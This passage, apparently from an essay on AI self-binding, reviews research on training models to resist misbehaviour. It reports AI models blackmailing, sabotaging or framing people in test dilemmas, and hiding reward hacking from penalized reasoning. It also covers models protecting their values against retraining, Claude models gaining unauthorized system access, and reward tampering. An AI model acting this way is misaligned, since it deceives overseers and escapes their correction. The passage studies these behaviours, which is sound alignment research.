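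The models then answered 4,174 questions, each with two possible answers. The bad answer always offered something useful to an agent with almost any goal, such as resources or protection from shutdown. The invented documents covered the situations in only some of the questions.

| What the model read about AI | Bad answers, situations covered | Bad answers, situations not covered |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
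| Ordinary text with most mentions of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. Tice and colleagues point out that many of the good documents show an AI considering the bad option before rejecting it, whereas training data with almost nothing about AI contains no examples of that choice. Average scores across seven tests of general ability fell by only 2 to 4 percentage points.

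One question resembles the choice that Everitt's self-modifying agents face. The model is designing its successor and can make it faithful either to the developers' goals or to the model's own values. The good answer is to choose the developers' goals, even though the model's own preferences may then disappear. A model that learns this lesson will protect the developers' objective rather than its own. Choosing an answer is also much easier than resisting a temptation, and Tice's models were too small to test in long tasks where they could act on their choices.

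In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested how larger models behaved in fictional dilemmas where a model could advance its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took such actions in 22% of trials.

Kutasov and colleagues first trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI turned down very similar opportunities to misbehave. This reduced the model's misbehaviour only to 15%. They then generated new transcripts with an extra instruction that led the AI to reason about its values, and removed the instruction before training. The AI turned down the opportunities in both sets of transcripts, but training on the new set reduced misbehaviour to about 3%. The model seems to have learned more from the AI's reasoning than from its refusals.

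In the most efficient training data, users rather than the AI faced the dilemmas. A user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or avoiding oversight, and the AI gave careful advice. Training on 3 million tokens of this advice reduced misbehaviour to about 1%. Training on transcripts of refusals took about 28 times as much text to do as well, and the model trained on advice also did better in a broader audit. A model might therefore learn more about self-binding from advising people how to handle their temptations than from practising with one particular precommitment device. No result yet shows this, since none of the tests offered the model such a device.

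The commitment a model has learned can't be inferred from its behaviour in training alone. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers et al., 2026) found that models given different documents about how they were supposed to behave could end up with different values after identical training on examples. Similarly, two models might learn to leave a reward button alone for different reasons, only one of which might apply to another reward button.

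### When training changes only what the model admits

A developer could also penalize a model whenever it shows signs of planning to tamper. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) that shows what can go wrong. In a small training run that was not part of any production model, a penalty for exploiting flaws in the scoring was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Such exploits may or may not involve tampering.

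Over the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The model left 11.2% of its shortcuts unmentioned at the start and 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the penalty, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the increase in unmentioned shortcuts.

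If shortcuts increased in proportion to the signs of them, every 100 at the start became 126 by the end. Those the model did not mention in its reasoning rose from about 11 to 46, while those it did mention fell only from 89 to 80. Anyone who relied on that reasoning would have thought the problem was shrinking. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give the run as an example of why Google does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

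A model rewarded for writing that it would never tamper could learn to write this regardless of what it did afterwards. This matters more as models need written reasoning less. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey's team at Anthropic is therefore working on monitors that inspect a model's internal activity.

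### A commitment that the developer writes

Anthropic's constitution for Claude describes the character and conduct the company wants from its models. Kutasov and colleagues used it as the standard for the advice in their training data. They also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories of well-behaved AI, which reduced the rate of blackmail in one test from 65% to 19%.

The extra instruction that worked best in their refusal experiments illustrates the commitment this kind of training aims for. It describes an AI that openly objects to a rule it finds unjust and argues for changing it, while "ultimately defaulting to humans to make the final decision". The AI is supposed to defer even when its own reasoning leads it to believe the humans are wrong. In one test, a model trained on the advice data considered blackmailing an engineer to avoid being wiped, but decided against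 it. Part of its reason was that a trustworthy system would accept the decisions of legitimate overseers "even when they conflict with my preferences".

This differs from the resolutions that Holton describes, which work by keeping a person from reconsidering. The model may reconsider as much as it likes, but its conclusion doesn't determine what it does. The commitment is closer to Ulysses giving his crew control of the ship. But the crew could restrain Ulysses whether or not he still agreed, while the model has only a trained disposition to let the humans decide. If further training or a persuasive argument weakens that disposition, nothing else in the commitment will restrain the model.

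Anthropic's constitution mostly binds others, as do the political constitutions Elster discusses, because Anthropic foresaw the conflict, chose the rule and trained the model to keep it.

One complication is that Claude wrote much of the training data. One version of Claude therefore helped restrain the next, which looks like an agent rewriting its later preferences. To produce the advice, Claude Sonnet 4 drafted and revised each user's problem, wrote a reply, then reread the whole conversation alongside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote the reply to fit. That last step mattered most. Without it, the trained model misbehaved in 19% of trials instead of about 1%.

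But Sonnet 4 did this because researchers asked it to. It didn't foresee a lapse of its own and decide to prevent it, and it gave up nothing it valued. The process works like self-binding, but the motive is missing. A patient who writes a self-binding directive with her clinician has that motive because she remembers earlier episodes, and she could also refuse.

A model could adopt a developer's commitment as its own in a similar way, but its agreement would be hard to interpret because training can also produce agreement. Kutasov and colleagues found that models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what they themselves think, even after training on the constitution. The gap persisted in Claude Opus 4.5. Better evidence that a model had adopted the commitment would be if it gave something up to get precommitment devices it needed and turned down useless ones.

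*Broadening the training set for alignment* proposes training models on a wider range of decisions, including whether to evade human control and how to think about their own goals. Decisions about self-binding would fit this program. The proposal also warns that the training could backfire if it amounts to lying to a highly intelligent system. For example, a developer might teach a model that a lock protects the model's own objective when it protects the developer's. A model that worked this out would have reason to distrust the lock and anything else it had learned the same way.

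### Whether the commitment survives further training

Developers keep training a model after teaching it how to behave, and some of that later training may reward the opposite behaviour. There is good evidence that a taught disposition can last through ordinary training. Tice and colleagues put all their models through the same second phase of training, which taught them to hold conversations and refuse harmful requests. Afterwards, when instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI gave bad answers 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text.

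The disposition doesn't have to be there from the start of training. When Tice and colleagues added the good documents only in the last 1% of the first phase, the model gave bad answers 15.2% of the time after the second phase and without that instruction, compared with 13.2% for a model trained on them throughout. They also cite Ji and colleagues (2025), who found that language models resist further training and tend to revert to what they learned first. This would favour commitments taught early over those a developer adds late to correct something the model has already learned.

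Kutasov and colleagues obtained a similar result with reinforcement learning. They gave documents about the constitution to one small model but not to another, then rewarded both for avoiding harm. The first model kept its lead on all their measures. This is a fairly easy test, because the later rewards favoured the same behaviour as the documents. It shows that further training need not erase a commitment, but not what happens when the rewards favour breaking it.

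A model might also help preserve what it has learned, as some models have acted to protect their values from retraining. This would make any commitment, good or bad, more durable and harder to correct. Tice and colleagues therefore suggest teaching good values before the later phases of training begin, so that a model is less likely to pick up a mistaken goal and then protect it.

The contrary evidence comes mainly from situations that the training didn't anticipate. Lindsey writes that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. In Kutasov's results, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had been trained directly on dilemmas like those in the tests, almost never resorted to blackmail. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on such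 dilemmas. Sonnet 4 also behaved worse in one test when the AI in the scenario wasn't called Claude.

A good score on a test of self-binding would therefore need support from other tests. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Claude, working on its own, trained models to do better on public benchmarks for all ten kinds of misbehaviour it worked on, without making the models less capable. If researchers built a benchmark for self-binding, Claude could probably raise scores on that too, but it would be harder to establish whether the models would then bind themselves outside the benchmark.

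Models can also reason their way around a commitment. By May 2026 Anthropic had applied Kutasov's methods to every production model since Opus 4.5. That summer, Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests that deliberately ran without some of the usual safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes these incidents partly to poor operational security. It also identifies motivated reasoning in the models and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Motivated reasoning is how Ainslie's smoker decides that today is an exception. It is especially dangerous when nothing external enforces a commitment, because the model itself judges whether the commitment applies.

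A trained commitment is hardest to maintain when further training rewards tampering. Kutasov and colleagues don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to exploit its rewards in an environment that encourages this. Reading about good behaviour doesn't change the rewards in the earlier example, where tampering earns 20 and honest work earns 10.

How long the commitment lasts depends on how often the agent breaks it at the start. Suppose each round of training on the observed reward doubles the odds that the agent tampers. An agent that starts by tampering 1% of the time will tamper half the time after about 7 rounds. One that starts at one in a million will take about 20. Making the initial tampering 10,000 times rarer therefore makes the commitment last only about three times as long.

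The second agent's commitment is more likely to survive in real training, because an agent learns only from what it tries. In 100,000 attempts at a task, an agent that tampers one time in a million has about a 10% chance of tampering even once, so it will probably never discover that tampering is rewarded, and its commitment will survive. An agent that tried to tamper 1.3% of the time, the rate at which *OWE-Bench* found agents trying to cheat on engineering tasks, would try about 1,300 times, and training would reinforce any tampering that worked. A commitment that makes tampering uncommon may therefore only delay it, while a much stronger one could last as long as the agent never finds the reward for tampering during training.

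A model that learns to exploit its rewards may also start to misbehave in other ways. Researchers have found that training a well-behaved model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it misbehave in many unrelated ways, an effect called emergent misalignment. Tice and colleagues note that MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) found this effect in realistic training. When Tice and colleagues tested their own documents about well-behaved AI, the documents didn't protect a model against it.

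A more effective remedy, inoculation prompting, changes the instructions the model receives during training. Tice and colleagues count it among the best current defences. The developer gives the bad behaviour an explicit context, for instance by telling the model that exploiting the scoring is acceptable in this exercise. A model that then exploits the scoring is following an instruction instead of breaking a rule, so it is less likely to learn to represent itself as a rule-breaker.

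Kutasov and colleagues used the same logic in reverse. They added an instruction to stop at nothing before each example of good behaviour, and training reduced misbehaviour more with the instruction than without it. In both cases, the model seems to learn from the difference between the instruction and the behaviour in the example.

Inoculation protects the rest of a model's character by permitting the model to tamper with its reward. The model still learns to tamper, and may keep doing so wherever it believes the permission applies. A developer who wants the model not to tamper has to prevent tampering from increasing the reward, either by grading more accurately or by putting the reward out of the model's reach.
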